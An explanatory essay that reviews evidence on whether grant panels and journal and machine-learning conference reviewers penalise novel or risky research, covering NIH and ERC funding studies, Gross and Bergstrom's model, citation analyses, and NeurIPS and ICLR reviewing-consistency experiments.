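The available evidence is against the assumption that reviewers disagree more about novel work. In the medical-school experiment, reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about familiar ones. A study of manuscripts submitted to 49 journals found no wider spread of scores for novel work.

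Reviewers may disagree more about risky projects. Gallo and Schmaling found that scores for the risky summaries were more spread out than scores for the control, and that the spread grew as the average score got worse. The scale may explain some of this. When most reviewers give a project a 1 or a 2, and 1 is the best possible score, their scores can't vary much. Scores closer to the middle can vary in both directions, even if reviewers are no less certain.

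Divided opinion can also help a proposal. Suppose a funder picks five reviewers at random from a large pool of experts, and the funding line is again 7.0. The table shows the approximate chance that the panel's mean score reaches the line.

| Average opinion in the pool | Experts mostly agree (standard deviation 1) | Experts are divided (standard deviation 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 1% | 19% |
| 7.5 | 87% | 67% |

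Disagreement among reviewers hurts a proposal with an average of 7.5, because an unlucky choice of reviewers can leave it unfunded, but helps one with an average of 6.0, because a lucky choice can get it funded. So even if novel proposals do divide reviewers, averaging does not explain a general penalty on novelty, though it can explain why some excellent but divisive projects are rejected.

### Proposing safer work

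Funders can only choose among the proposals they receive, and applicants may hold back ideas that they expect a panel to dislike.

The most quoted evidence comes from Fast Grants, a private scheme for COVID-19 research that launched in April 2020. *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021) reports that the application form took less than half an hour to complete and that decisions initially took 48 hours. The organisers later surveyed recipients about their other funding. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing money without constraints. The scheme had made some 260 grants, and about 80 people answered the survey. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) reports that 44% said they would pursue hypotheses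 that others consider unlikely.

These answers suggest that many scientists are not doing the research they would choose, but don't show that fear of reviewers is the reason. A grant holder without constraints would also be free of budget rules and promises made in the original application. Some respondents wanted to work outside their usual field or be more ambitious. The respondents had won money for urgent pandemic research and may not be typical.

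Interviews provide more direct evidence about reviewers. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* compares five large project grants, from the ERC and a Dutch scheme, with research funded by three Dutch prizes. The risky elements in the project proposals could all fail without endangering the whole project. In interviews, the researchers explained this as a response to highly selective peer review. In *Rethinking success, integrity, and culture in research (part 2)*, researchers and PhD students said they had heard of applicants who won grants for work they had already finished and then spent the money on innovative projects. This is hearsay, but where it happens, the proposal will look safer than the research the grant pays for.

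### Why review before the work favours safer questions

Gross and Bergstrom offer a mathematical explanation for this caution that does not require reviewers to be biased. They assume that scientists value an experiment for how much it changes people's beliefs. Before anyone has done the experiment, its expected value is

value = Σ (probability of an outcome) × (value of the change in beliefs it would cause),

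where Σ means adding up over all possible outcomes. The answer depends on whose probabilities go into the formula. An investigator who is planning a publication uses her own probabilities to predict how much the result will surprise her peers. A grant panel uses the reviewers' probabilities.

Suppose an experiment can show for certain whether a claim is true. The investigator is 90% sure it is, but the reviewers put the probability at 10%. In one version of the model, the value of a change in belief is the square of its size. If the claim proves true, the reviewers' belief rises from 0.1 to 1, which is worth 0.9², or 0.81. If it proves false, their belief falls from 0.1 to 0, which is worth 0.01.

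The investigator expects the published result to be worth

0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.73.

The reviewers, judging the proposal, expect it to be worth

0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

Reviewers would learn as much as the investigator predicts if she turned out to be right, but they don't expect her to be. In general, if reviewers give a claim a probability of *r*, they value a decisive test of it at *r*(1 − *r*), which is highest when *r* is one-half. The table shows three claims, and the investigator is 90% sure of each.

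| Reviewers' belief in the claim | Value to reviewers before the work | Value the investigator expects from publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An investigator who cares most about publishing should test the claim her peers doubt. If she needs a grant first, she should choose the question they consider open. The table also suggests why applicants benefit from preliminary results. If pilot data raised the reviewers' belief from 10% to 30%, the value they see in the project would more than double.

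Even an investigator who cares only about publication should limit how far she goes against the consensus, because experiments are rarely decisive. If her peers are almost certain that she is wrong, they will dismiss a surprising result as a fluke.

In these examples all the reviewers agree with one another. Gross and Bergstrom also consider a field that is divided over whether there is life on Mars. Seventy per cent of its scientists are convinced that there is none, and the other 30% are equally convinced that there is. A decisive test is worth 1 to anyone it proves wrong and 0 to everyone else. Reviewers who think only about their own beliefs will value the test at 0, because each of them expects to be proved right. Reviewers who think about what the whole field would learn will value it at 0.3 if they doubt there is life and at 0.7 if they believe in it. Their average is

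0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

Gross and Bergstrom suggest that panel meetings can help controversial proposals by showing reviewers that their field is divided. Lane and colleagues' results suggest that meetings could hurt them, since critical scores seemed to make reviewers more critical. Neither paper tests which effect is stronger.

The model leaves out a lot, including differences in how much questions matter. A funder might reasonably support an unlikely treatment for a common disease. The argument is also mathematical, and the only evidence Gross and Bergstrom offer for its prediction of cautious proposals is their own experience and the Fast Grants survey. Changing grant review might not remove the caution. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* argues that the scientific community cannot reward risk-taking directly, because outsiders cannot verify how hard a scientist worked or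 how much risk she took. The incentives that encourage hard work can therefore discourage risk-taking.

The funding records give mixed support to the idea that applicants avoid proposing novel work. Rejection by the ERC seemed to discourage early-career researchers from such work, but the Swiss Sinergia scheme attracted researchers with a record of it. Applicants may be less cautious when a funder asks for groundbreaking projects, as Sinergia did.

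### Novelty, risk and low success rates

Reviewers who are cautious about visible problems would mark down risky projects. They would mark down a novel project only if its novelty also made success less certain, for example because nobody had done a pilot study. Discussion and averaging work against proposals with obvious flaws or divided reviews, which is also more typical of risky work than of novel work. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, reviewers mark down claims they think are probably false, so a new question on which they have no firm view could do very well. Applicants' expectations, by contrast, could affect novel work directly. Scientists who believe that panels dislike new ideas may not submit theirs, whether or not the belief is true. Funders would then receive fewer novel proposals, even if reviewers scored them fairly.

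This could explain why riskier NIH grants were renewed less often while grants on newer topics did better. It does not explain the result of the medical-school experiment, where most of the estimated novelty penalty remained after the researchers adjusted for feasibility. If that penalty is real, reviewers may have misread unfamiliar ideas, as Boudreau and colleagues propose.

When success rates are low, marking a proposal down for novelty or risk cuts its chance of funding by a larger proportion. Suppose applications' final scores follow a bell curve and reviewers take half a standard deviation off one proposal. If the funder supports 30% of applications, the proposal's chance falls by about half, from 30% to about 15%. If the funder supports only 10%, its chance falls by more than 60%, from 10% to just under 4%.

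A high funding line also makes it harder for proposals that divide a panel to get funded. If one of five reviewers gives a 4 out of 10, the other four must average 7.75 for the overall mean to reach 7.0, and 9.0 for it to reach 8.0. The mean cannot reach 9.0 even if all four give a 10. People who like disagreement among reviewers also become less willing to fund projects that provoke it when money is short. In a second experiment by Carson and colleagues, 250 scientists each chose four projects out of ten and then had to drop one because of a budget cut. They tended to drop projects with more divided scores. When the budget grew instead, they showed no clear preference for adding such projects.

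The effect of seeing colleagues' scores depends less on the success rate. Lane and colleagues tried funding cutoffs that accepted between 5% and 50% of proposals, and using reviewers' revised scores changed a substantial share of the winners even when the cutoff was generous.

A lower success rate gives applicants a reason to choose questions that reviewers already consider open. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, a funder that supports every project worth at least 0.20 to its reviewers would accept a test of a claim that the reviewers think is 30% likely. If competition raised the threshold to 0.22, the same proposal would fail, and the applicant would need a claim that the reviewers think is at least 33% likely.

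## When is a penalty on novelty a mistake?

A panel that marks down a novel proposal may be right to do so, since many untried ideas fail. The penalty is a mistake only if it exceeds the true difference in expected value between the novel proposal and a conventional one. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

### Comparing expected values

Suppose a familiar project has an 80% chance of producing a result worth 10 units to the funder, while a novel project has a much lower chance of producing one worth 100. Assume for now that failure is worth nothing.

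| Project | Chance of success | Value of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80% | 10 | 8 |
| Novel, with better odds | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Novel, with worse odds | 5% | 100 | 5 |

At 10%, the novel project should score higher, so any penalty is a mistake. At 5%, it should score three units lower, and only a larger deduction would be a mistake. The fair value of *β*, the effect of novelty on the score in the earlier formula, is therefore the amount by which novelty changes expected value. This amount can be negative.

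The two projects are equally worth funding when the novel one has an 8% chance of success, and reviewers can hardly judge an untried idea that precisely. Records of similar projects would help only if there were many. A funder would need about 185 past projects to have an 80% chance of telling a 10% success rate from a 5% one.

A failed project can also be useful if it saves other scientists from trying the same thing. Suppose a failure is worth *f* for either project. With a 5% chance of success, the novel project is worth 5 + 0.95*f* and the familiar one 8 + 0.2*f*, so the novel project is better if *f* is above 4. That is a lot for a negative result, since the familiar project is worth only 10 if it succeeds. Other scientists also have to hear about the failure, and Lindner and Nakamura (2015) point out in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* that scientists rarely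 publish results that fail to support their own hypotheses.

### What happens to novel papers

Real proposals don't come with known odds and payoffs, so researchers have looked at how novel papers fare after publication. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, followed about a million papers from 2001 for 14 years. They used the measure that they later applied to ERC applicants, which looks for new pairs of journals in a paper's references. Only 11% of papers had any new pair. They called the top 1% in each field highly novel and compared them with papers that had no new pairs, adjusting for field and for the number of authors and references:

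- Citations to highly novel papers were 15% more spread out.
- The odds of being among the 1% most cited papers in the field were 40% higher.
- Among papers with equal citations, the odds of being cited by one of these top papers were 26% higher.
- Highly novel papers appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal.

Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in their first three years, and became more likely only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years. This advantage came from citations in other fields, with no clear gain in the paper's own field, where a funder would usually look for reviewers.

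A 40% increase in the odds of a top paper raises a 1% chance to only about 1.4%, or four extra top papers per thousand. If novel projects were also 10% less likely to produce a publishable result, a top paper would have to be worth about 40 ordinary ones for the novel projects to be as valuable as conventional ones. Some funders would accept that trade, but the citation figures don't show that every funder should.

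Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, found a larger advantage using the measure of rare journal pairs. Their full data cover 17.9 million papers. They counted a paper from 1990 to 2000 as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited after eight years. The table shows hits per 100 papers.

| References overall | Without unusual pairs | With unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
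| More conventional than the median | 5.82 | 9.11 |
| Less conventional than the median | 2.05 | 5.33 |

Uzzi and colleagues emphasise the hit rate of 9.11 per 100 for papers that add a few unusual combinations to very conventional work. But unusual combinations were associated with about 3.3 extra hits per 100 papers among both very conventional and less conventional papers. These results give some support to a reviewer who prefers new ideas with a familiar foundation, but not to one who distrusts unusual combinations in general.

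Both studies cover only published papers, so they leave out novel projects that never produced one. If journals hold novel work to a higher standard, the novel papers they publish will also be unusually good. So the figures probably make novel proposals look better than they are.

Later researchers have questioned both measures of novelty. Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020), in *New and atypical combinations*, tested them on 230,854 physics papers by comparing the real data with a version with shuffled references. Wang's measure did not separate novel papers well from the rest and mostly reflected the structure of the citation network. Uzzi's overlapped heavily with measures of how interdisciplinary a paper is. The two often disagreed about which papers were novel, and both missed some that had led to Nobel Prizes. Part of the citation advantage may therefore come from crossing fields rather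 than from new ideas.

Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, found more support for Uzzi's measure. They used F1000Prime, a service where experts recommend biomedical papers and tag them with labels such as "new finding". Papers that scored one standard deviation higher on a revised version of Uzzi's measure received 7.5% more of these tags. Wang's measure agreed with the experts on only some tags. The link is modest even for Uzzi's measure. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers*, matched experts' judgements better by calculating how far apart a paper's keywords are.

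Papers that are new in more ways are not always cited more. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) used a language model to sort 15,322 papers in *Nature Communications* by whether their theory, methods or results were new. Papers with new results but no new theory or methods received more citations than papers that were new in all three ways. The most novel papers may have been less useful, or citation counts may understate their value.

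### How well do scores predict results?

Reviewers can set a fair penalty only if they have some idea which projects will turn out well. In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested this on 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 (their paper is annotated in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*). They compared grants from the same study section and year, and adjusted for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. A score one standard deviation worse, about ten percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers, and 22% fewer papers among the 0.1% most cited. This last result suggests that panels did not seem to be overlooking the most influential work among the grants they funded.

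*Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015) seems much less encouraging. It covers 6,873 new grants from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of NIH, and counts the papers from each grant that were among the 10% most cited on their topic. Grants with better review scores tended to produce more of these papers, but the difference was small. If someone picked a more successful grant and a less successful one at random, the more successful grant would have the better score only 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

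These results are compatible. The average grant in Li and Agha's data received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A loss of 15% is about 43 citations, which is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. If scores and citations followed bell curves, a link that weak would give about 0.53 on the heart institute's scale. This is only a rough check, because real citations are much more skewed. Scores are therefore almost useless for predicting which of two grants will be cited more, but a 15% difference can still add up to many citations over thousands of grants.

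Some of that difference may be due to larger budgets. At the heart institute, grants with better scores also had larger budgets, and scores did not predict the number of top papers per million dollars. Li and Agha's main comparisons do not adjust for budgets.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants in Li and Agha's data that scored in the best 20%. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in results, and 17% of the grants with the best possible percentile produced no citations.

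### Why funded grants cannot settle the question

A score can look useless among winners even if it was very useful in choosing them. Lindner and Nakamura illustrate this with a screening test for trainee pilots. The test's correlation with success in training was 0.64 across all applicants but only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores, because everyone in that group had done well on the test.

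NIH data have the same problem. In 2007 and 2008, the agency funded at least 95% of new R01 applications in the best tenth, but only 3% of those between the 35th and 40th percentiles. Staff chose the lower-ranked exceptions individually and often negotiated changes to the project first, so they are weak evidence about the applications NIH turned down.

The size of the distortion is hard to know because nobody can see how rejected projects would have turned out. Fang and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of about 0.09 between scores and results among funded projects. Across all applications, the correlation would be about 0.2 if the underlying scores follow a bell curve, or about 0.4 if every percentile point matters equally.

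The missing projects matter even more for novelty, because if panels wrongly reject most novel proposals, the projects that would prove the mistake never enter the data. A better test than the patent comparison in NIH renewals would be to compare novel and familiar grants that received equal scores. If reviewers had unfairly deducted points for novelty, the novel grants should do better. Li and Agha did not measure novelty, so their results can't be used for this test.

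### Grants below the usual line

In 2009, the US Congress gave NIH $10.4 billion in an economic stimulus law. The agency spent some of it on applications that it had already reviewed but could not afford to fund. By NIH's count, it funded 3,869 of these in 2009 and another 628 in 2010. NHLBI, NIH's heart institute, extended funding to applications ranked from just past the 15th percentile to the 25th.

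Danthi and colleagues compared 165 of the heart institute's stimulus grants with 458 grants that met its usual funding line the same year. They reported in *Circulation Research* in 2015 that the stimulus grants were smaller and shorter but had about the same citation impact per million dollars. If so, the institute lost little by funding proposals that fell somewhat short of that line.

Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, compared stimulus projects with regular ones across the whole agency and found that the stimulus projects did modestly worse. Their papers had 13.8% less impact per dollar, and they were 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce papers in the top 5%. These differences almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for features such as team size and earlier funding. The heart institute's 165 grants were probably too few to reveal a gap of this size,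 because citations vary widely from grant to grant.

Park and colleagues also found that citation impact varied more among the regular projects, which they take as evidence against the complaint that NIH avoids risk. But more successful projects tend to have more variable citations anyway, and NIH had to spend the stimulus money within two years, which may have led staff to choose safe projects that could start immediately. The stimulus grants suggest that scores near the funding line are imprecise. They don't suggest that reviewers marked novel proposals too low, because neither comparison separated novel projects from familiar ones.

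### The case for caution

Public funders have to justify failed projects to taxpayers, and a failure is easier to defend if the panel thought the project was likely to work. Preferring projects that seem likely to work is partly self-protection, but a funder that loses public support may have less to spend on research of any kind.

There are also many bad new ideas. Suppose that one in 20 novel ideas would work, compared with half of familiar ones, and that a panel approves 80% of the ideas that would work and 20% of those that wouldn't. Out of 1,000 novel ideas, it approves 40 good ones and 190 bad ones, so 17% of the approved ideas will succeed. Out of 1,000 familiar ideas, it approves 400 good ones and 100 bad ones, so 80% will succeed. Reviewers who were equally impressed by a novel and a familiar proposal would therefore be right to think the novel one less likely to succeed. But they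 might still be wrong to prefer the familiar one, because with the payoffs used earlier, an approved novel idea is worth about 17 and an approved familiar one 8.

Applicants' estimates of success are unreliable because people who overestimate an idea are the most likely to propose it, and because applicants gain from a grant even if the idea fails. Lindner and Nakamura add that apparent successes can be misleading, because most papers that report novel effects exaggerate them or are wrong. If half the apparent successes in the first example were false, the novel project's real chance of success would fall from 10% to 5%, and a penalty would be justified.

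Critics of cautious review often cite the geneticist Mario Capecchi, whose story *NIH Peer Review* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2012) retells. In 1980 he proposed three projects to NIH, including a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Reviewers thought that project had almost no chance of working and advised him to drop it. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work that followed. The reviewers clearly underestimated the project, if only because even a small chance of such a result was worth a lot. But scientists who ignored similar advice and failed do not become famous, so Capecchi's success cannot show how often such advice is bad.

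### Spreading the risk

Capecchi called his choice "a big gamble" and said that his NIH funding would have ended if it had failed. A scientist in that position may sensibly prefer an 80% chance of a small success to a 10% chance of a large one, even if the gamble has the higher expected value. A funder with many projects has less reason to prefer the safer option, because a few large successes can make up for the failures.

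The table compares two programmes with the same number of grants. One funds only novel projects, each with a 10% chance of a result worth 100, and the other funds only familiar projects, each with an 80% chance of a result worth 10.

| Grants in each programme | Chance that every novel project fails | Chance that the novel programme produces less in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 72% |
| 10 | 35% | 35% |
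| 100 | Under 0.01% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | 2% |

The advantage is clear only when a funder makes many grants. A small foundation that makes ten has a one-in-three chance of getting nothing from the novel programme. NIH was approving about 4,000 new R01 projects a year in 2012, according to Azoulay and colleagues, so it could bear far more risk than any of its applicants. It could also take some of the risk off scientists, for example by funding people for long periods instead of funding single projects.

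The calculation assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently. If a hundred grants all rely on the same unproven technique, they may all fail together. Funding more projects also doesn't help if the novel ones are worth less on average than the familiar ones. If the novel projects had only a 5% chance of success, a thousand of them would be worth about 5,000 on average, compared with 8,000 for the familiar programme, and the funder would almost certainly do worse by choosing them.

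### Fair scores and a poor portfolio

Even if every score is fair, a panel can choose a poor set of grants. Suppose a funder can afford two projects. Two familiar proposals test similar treatments for the same disease. Each has an independent 80% chance of success, but a second success would add nothing. The third proposal is the novel one, with a 5% chance of a result worth 100.

Judged separately, the familiar proposals are worth 8 each and the novel one 5, so reviewers are right to score the novel one lower. But once the funder has chosen one familiar project, the other helps only if the first fails. It therefore adds only 1.6, which is the 0.2 chance that the first fails, times the 0.8 chance that the second succeeds, times the value of 10. The two familiar projects are worth 9.6 together, while one familiar project and the novel one are worth 13.

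To fix this, the funder needs someone to compare whole sets of projects after the panel has scored them. Raising the novel proposal's score would be the wrong fix, because judged on its own it is worth less than either of the others. NIH's institutes have had some room to make such comparisons. In 2007 and 2008, about 15% of the new R01 grants in Lindner and Nakamura's data went to applications that would not have been funded on scores alone. The data do not include novelty, so they cannot show whether the institutes used these exceptions to add new approaches.

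## Do machine-learning conferences penalise unconventional papers?

Grant panels judge proposed work, while machine-learning conferences judge finished papers. If reviewers distrust new ideas mainly because nobody knows whether they will work, conferences should treat novelty better than funders do. Evidence from journals, which also review finished papers, fits this expectation. The evidence from conferences is less direct, because the main studies did not compare novel submissions with equally good familiar ones. Conference reviewers do often disagree, and they give no visible credit to papers that later change the direction of research.

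### How a conference decides

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at large annual conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how NeurIPS chose papers in 2021. At least three reviewers read nearly every paper without knowing who wrote it, and scored it from 1 to 10. Authors had a week to reply, and the reviewers then discussed the paper. An area chair, who oversaw reviews for a batch of papers, recommended acceptance or rejection, and more senior chairs helped settle borderline cases. The conference accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions (25.6%).

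Authors can use the reply to correct a reviewer who has misunderstood a new idea. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) looked at papers with one review at least two points below all the others. Half of these lone critics later raised their scores. ICLR accepted 53% of the papers whose low score rose, compared with 19% of the rest. Some reviewers may have changed their scores only once the decision was clear, so these figures may overstate the reply's effect.

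Rejection is also less final for a conference paper than for a grant proposal. Authors can revise a paper and submit it to another conference, whereas a project without funding may never happen.

### Evidence from 49 journals

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, studied 27,323 manuscripts submitted to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physics journals. They measured novelty and conventionality with Uzzi's method, which is based on pairs of journals in the references, and adjusted for journal, year, and the numbers of authors and references.

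The journals accepted the most novel fifth of papers 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.6). The average acceptance rate was 32%. The difference was larger for conventional references, with the most conventional fifth accepted 19.9 points more often than the least conventional fifth. Papers that added a few unusual combinations to mostly familiar references generally had the best chance of acceptance.

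Editors accounted for most of the novel papers' advantage. They were 5.6 percentage points more likely to send the most novel papers out for review than the least novel. Outside reviewers treated novel and familiar papers about equally in the combined data, although in physics they were 5.8 points more likely to recommend the most novel ones. When reviewers were equally enthusiastic, editors were still 7.0 points more likely to accept the most novel papers, and 18.1 points more likely at *Cell*.

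The main weakness is that many rejected papers are missing. The researchers calculated novelty mostly from published versions, so the data include a rejected manuscript only if they could find it in print later. About half of *Cell*'s rejections are absent, and the physics sample contains 6,785 of 44,350 submissions. Suppose that journals accept 20% of both novel and familiar papers, but that researchers can trace 60% of the familiar rejections and only 45% of the novel ones. The data would then show acceptance rates of 29% for familiar papers and 36% for novel ones, a slightly larger gap than Teplitskiy and colleagues found. They think a severe bias is unlikely, partly because novelty in the submitted versions of some *Cell* papers also predicted acceptance. But that check mainly addresses changes made during revision, not the missing papers.

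The way authors present a new idea may matter too. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, found that reviewers for *Nature Communications* were more positive about highly innovative papers when the authors promoted them strongly. They studied only papers that the journal published, so they could not tell whether other novel papers had been rejected because of their reviews.

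The 49-journal result is compatible with the funding studies. It fits Gross and Bergstrom's argument that results can persuade sceptical reviewers in a way that a proposal cannot. Novel ideas may also be weaker on average at the proposal stage, before researchers have dropped the ones that fail. But the result may not apply to conferences, which have no journal editors to favour novel papers. Area chairs have the most similar role, but they are unpaid researchers who may share the reviewers' tastes.

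### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment as the conference's chairs and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated it in 2021.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two decisions | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
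| Disagreement if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other turned down | 49% | 51% |

Roughly half the accepted papers would therefore have been different if the conference had started again with new reviewers. Reviewing was no less consistent in 2021 than in 2014, even though submissions had grown more than fivefold.

Some of the disagreements were minor. When the 2021 chairs asked area chairs and senior area chairs about the split decisions, 48% of the responses described the paper as borderline. The committees agreed much less about which papers deserved talks or other prominent slots. One picked 29 and the other 25, with only three in common.

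Cortes and Lawrence also separated the 2014 scores into the part that all of a paper's reviewers shared, the strictness of each reviewer, and each reviewer's individual opinion of the paper. After they removed strictness, the shared part and the individual part were about equal.

In 2014, reviewers also answered a separate yes-or-no question about whether a paper was different enough from typical submissions to have a major impact. The two committees' average answers correlated at only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for their overall scores. Reviewers thus seem to have agreed less about which papers were unusual and promising than about which were good, although a yes-or-no question is also a cruder measure than a ten-point scale. The answers still contained some information that the overall scores lacked. Among accepted papers, they correlated with later citations at 0.16, compared with 0.05 for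 the overall scores, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Cortes and Lawrence searched for all 1,264 rejected papers and found 680, of which 427 had appeared in other journals or conferences. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the papers NeurIPS accepted. Among the rejected papers, overall scores correlated with citations at 0.22, so reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones. This may be partly because accepted papers all have fairly similar scores, as with funded NIH grants.

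### Random decisions and a novelty penalty

Neither experiment measured novelty, and random decisions do not hurt novel papers more than others. A consistent penalty would not appear as disagreement between the committees, because if both rejected every unusual paper, they would agree about those papers.

Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that choose papers by counting their references. The committees would be consistent but choose badly. The two chairs argue that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, inconsistent mistakes are better, because then the same type of paper does not lose every time.

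Researchers can resubmit a rejected paper to another conference. A paper with a 25% chance of acceptance at each conference has a 58% chance of getting into at least one of three, if the decisions are independent. If reviewers everywhere dislike its approach and this cuts each chance to 10%, the chance of getting into at least one falls to 27%.

Statistical models of peer review have trouble detecting a dislike of unconventional papers. Cortes and Lawrence and Arbuzov and colleagues all treat the part of a score that reviewers share as the paper's quality. If all reviewers distrust unfamiliar methods, both models will underestimate the quality of papers that use them.

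Reviewers may share a distrust of unconventional papers. In *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, Rogers and Augenstein (2020) argue that reviewers in natural language processing use shortcuts when papers are hard to compare. They may check whether a method beats the best existing results, whether its topic is fashionable, or whether the paper resembles others that conferences have accepted. A new approach with no earlier results to beat can fail all of these checks.

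Their case rests mainly on experience and examples, one of which also shows the value of resubmission. The paper on ELMo, an influential language model, received low scores from ICLR reviewers but won an award at another conference after it was resubmitted.

### ICLR scores up to the 2027 round

ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so outsiders can study the kind of decisions that NeurIPS mostly keeps private. Decisions at the two conferences seem about equally noisy. *The Review Lottery* (2026) used ICLR's scores to simulate two committees and reproduced the disagreement rate of the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

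Arbuzov and colleagues examined the first-round scores, which reviewers give before the authors reply. They estimated how closely two reviews of the same paper agree, then simulated a conference that accepts the 32% of papers with the highest average scores. The last two columns of the table come from these simulations.

| ICLR year | Papers reviewed | Correlation between two reviews | Accepted papers that new reviewers would accept again | Best tenth of papers rejected |
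|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 56% | 13% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 54% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 52% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 47% | 25% |

At a correlation of 0.19, the average of three reviews has a reliability of 0.41, below the 0.50 to 0.65 of the Norwegian funders.

Careless reviewing does not seem to explain the decline up to 2025. Reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more in 2025 than in 2023, but the scores of different papers moved closer together. The share of reviews giving an 8, a clear vote to accept, fell from 12.0% to 7.8%. Either fewer submissions stood out or reviewers became more reluctant to say that one did.

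In 2027, the conference also reduced the number of possible scores from six to four, and papers received about three reviews each instead of nearly four. In the simulations, the share of accepted papers that belonged among the best 32% fell by 5.4 percentage points between 2026 and 2027. Having fewer possible scores and fewer reviews accounted for 4.7 points of the fall, and noisier reviews accounted for the other 0.7.

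Arbuzov and colleagues did not measure novelty. Weaker scores hurt good papers of every kind, and they would hurt novel papers more only if those papers depended on something the new process lacks, such as a very high score from one enthusiastic reviewer.

### Papers that later changed the field

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tested whether ICLR reviewers recognise work that redirects later research. The study covers 36,113 submissions from 2017 to 2025 and uses a recent measure of disruption. An algorithm follows chains of citations between ICLR papers and gives each paper two vectors, or lists of numbers. One vector, *p*, represents the earlier work that led to the paper, and the other, *f*, represents the work that followed. The paper's score is

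disruption = 1 − (*f* · *p*) / (|*f*| |*p*|).

The fraction is close to 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, so a paper scores high if the research after it looks unlike the research before it.

The average disruption score was 0.760 for accepted papers and 0.762 for rejected ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 10.3% of the rejected papers were in the most disruptive tenth, compared with 9.5% of the accepted ones. Reviewers' average scores were almost uncorrelated with disruption (−0.003), although Huang seems to have calculated this only for accepted papers.

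In Huang's results, ICLR neither favoured nor penalised papers that turned out to be disruptive. That is disappointing if a conference hopes to find such papers, but it is weak evidence about novelty. Disruption depends on what other researchers did later, so a very original paper that nobody followed up would not count as disruptive. The measure also covers only 62% of the submissions and ignores citations from outside ICLR. Many rejected papers never reappeared, so they had little chance to influence anyone. The size of the rejected group is also unclear, because Huang gives the same results for 13,716 papers in one place and 7,167 in another.

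Huang also argues that reviewers undervalue papers that connect separate topics. On average, these papers ranked 15 percentile points higher on disruption than on review scores. But any group of unusually disruptive papers will show such a gap if reviewers give it average scores. Another group, which Huang calls "recognition-misaligned", has a gap of 59 points, but a large gap was almost guaranteed because Huang included only papers with high disruption and low or divided scores.

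### New topics and equal scores

In another study of ICLR, *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026), Xu, Dai and colleagues sorted 50,289 papers from 2021 to 2026 into 219 topics to see whether papers with the same average score had the same chance of acceptance. Among papers that scored about 5.0, the conference accepted 52.6% in the five most successful topics and 6.6% in the five least successful.

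Comparing only the most extreme topics exaggerates the difference. In 2026, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics at that score was 6.2 percentage points, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 15.3 points. Chance alone could produce gaps of about this size. If every topic had a true acceptance rate of 30% and between 50 and 100 papers, the median gap would be 4 to 6 points and the gap between the percentiles 12 to 17. However, a joint test that counted each paper once found an effect of topic (*p* = 0.028), so some of the differences are probably real, but the typical one may be small.

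Papers on new topics were accepted more often than papers on older ones. Xu and colleagues compared ten fast-growing topics, such as test-time scaling (letting a model do more computation before it answers), with ten older topics that were shrinking or growing slowly, such as graph neural networks. In 2026, the average acceptance rate was 32.5% for the fast-growing topics and 24.6% for the older ones, against 28.5% for the whole conference. The two groups had similar median scores, 4.29 and 4.22.

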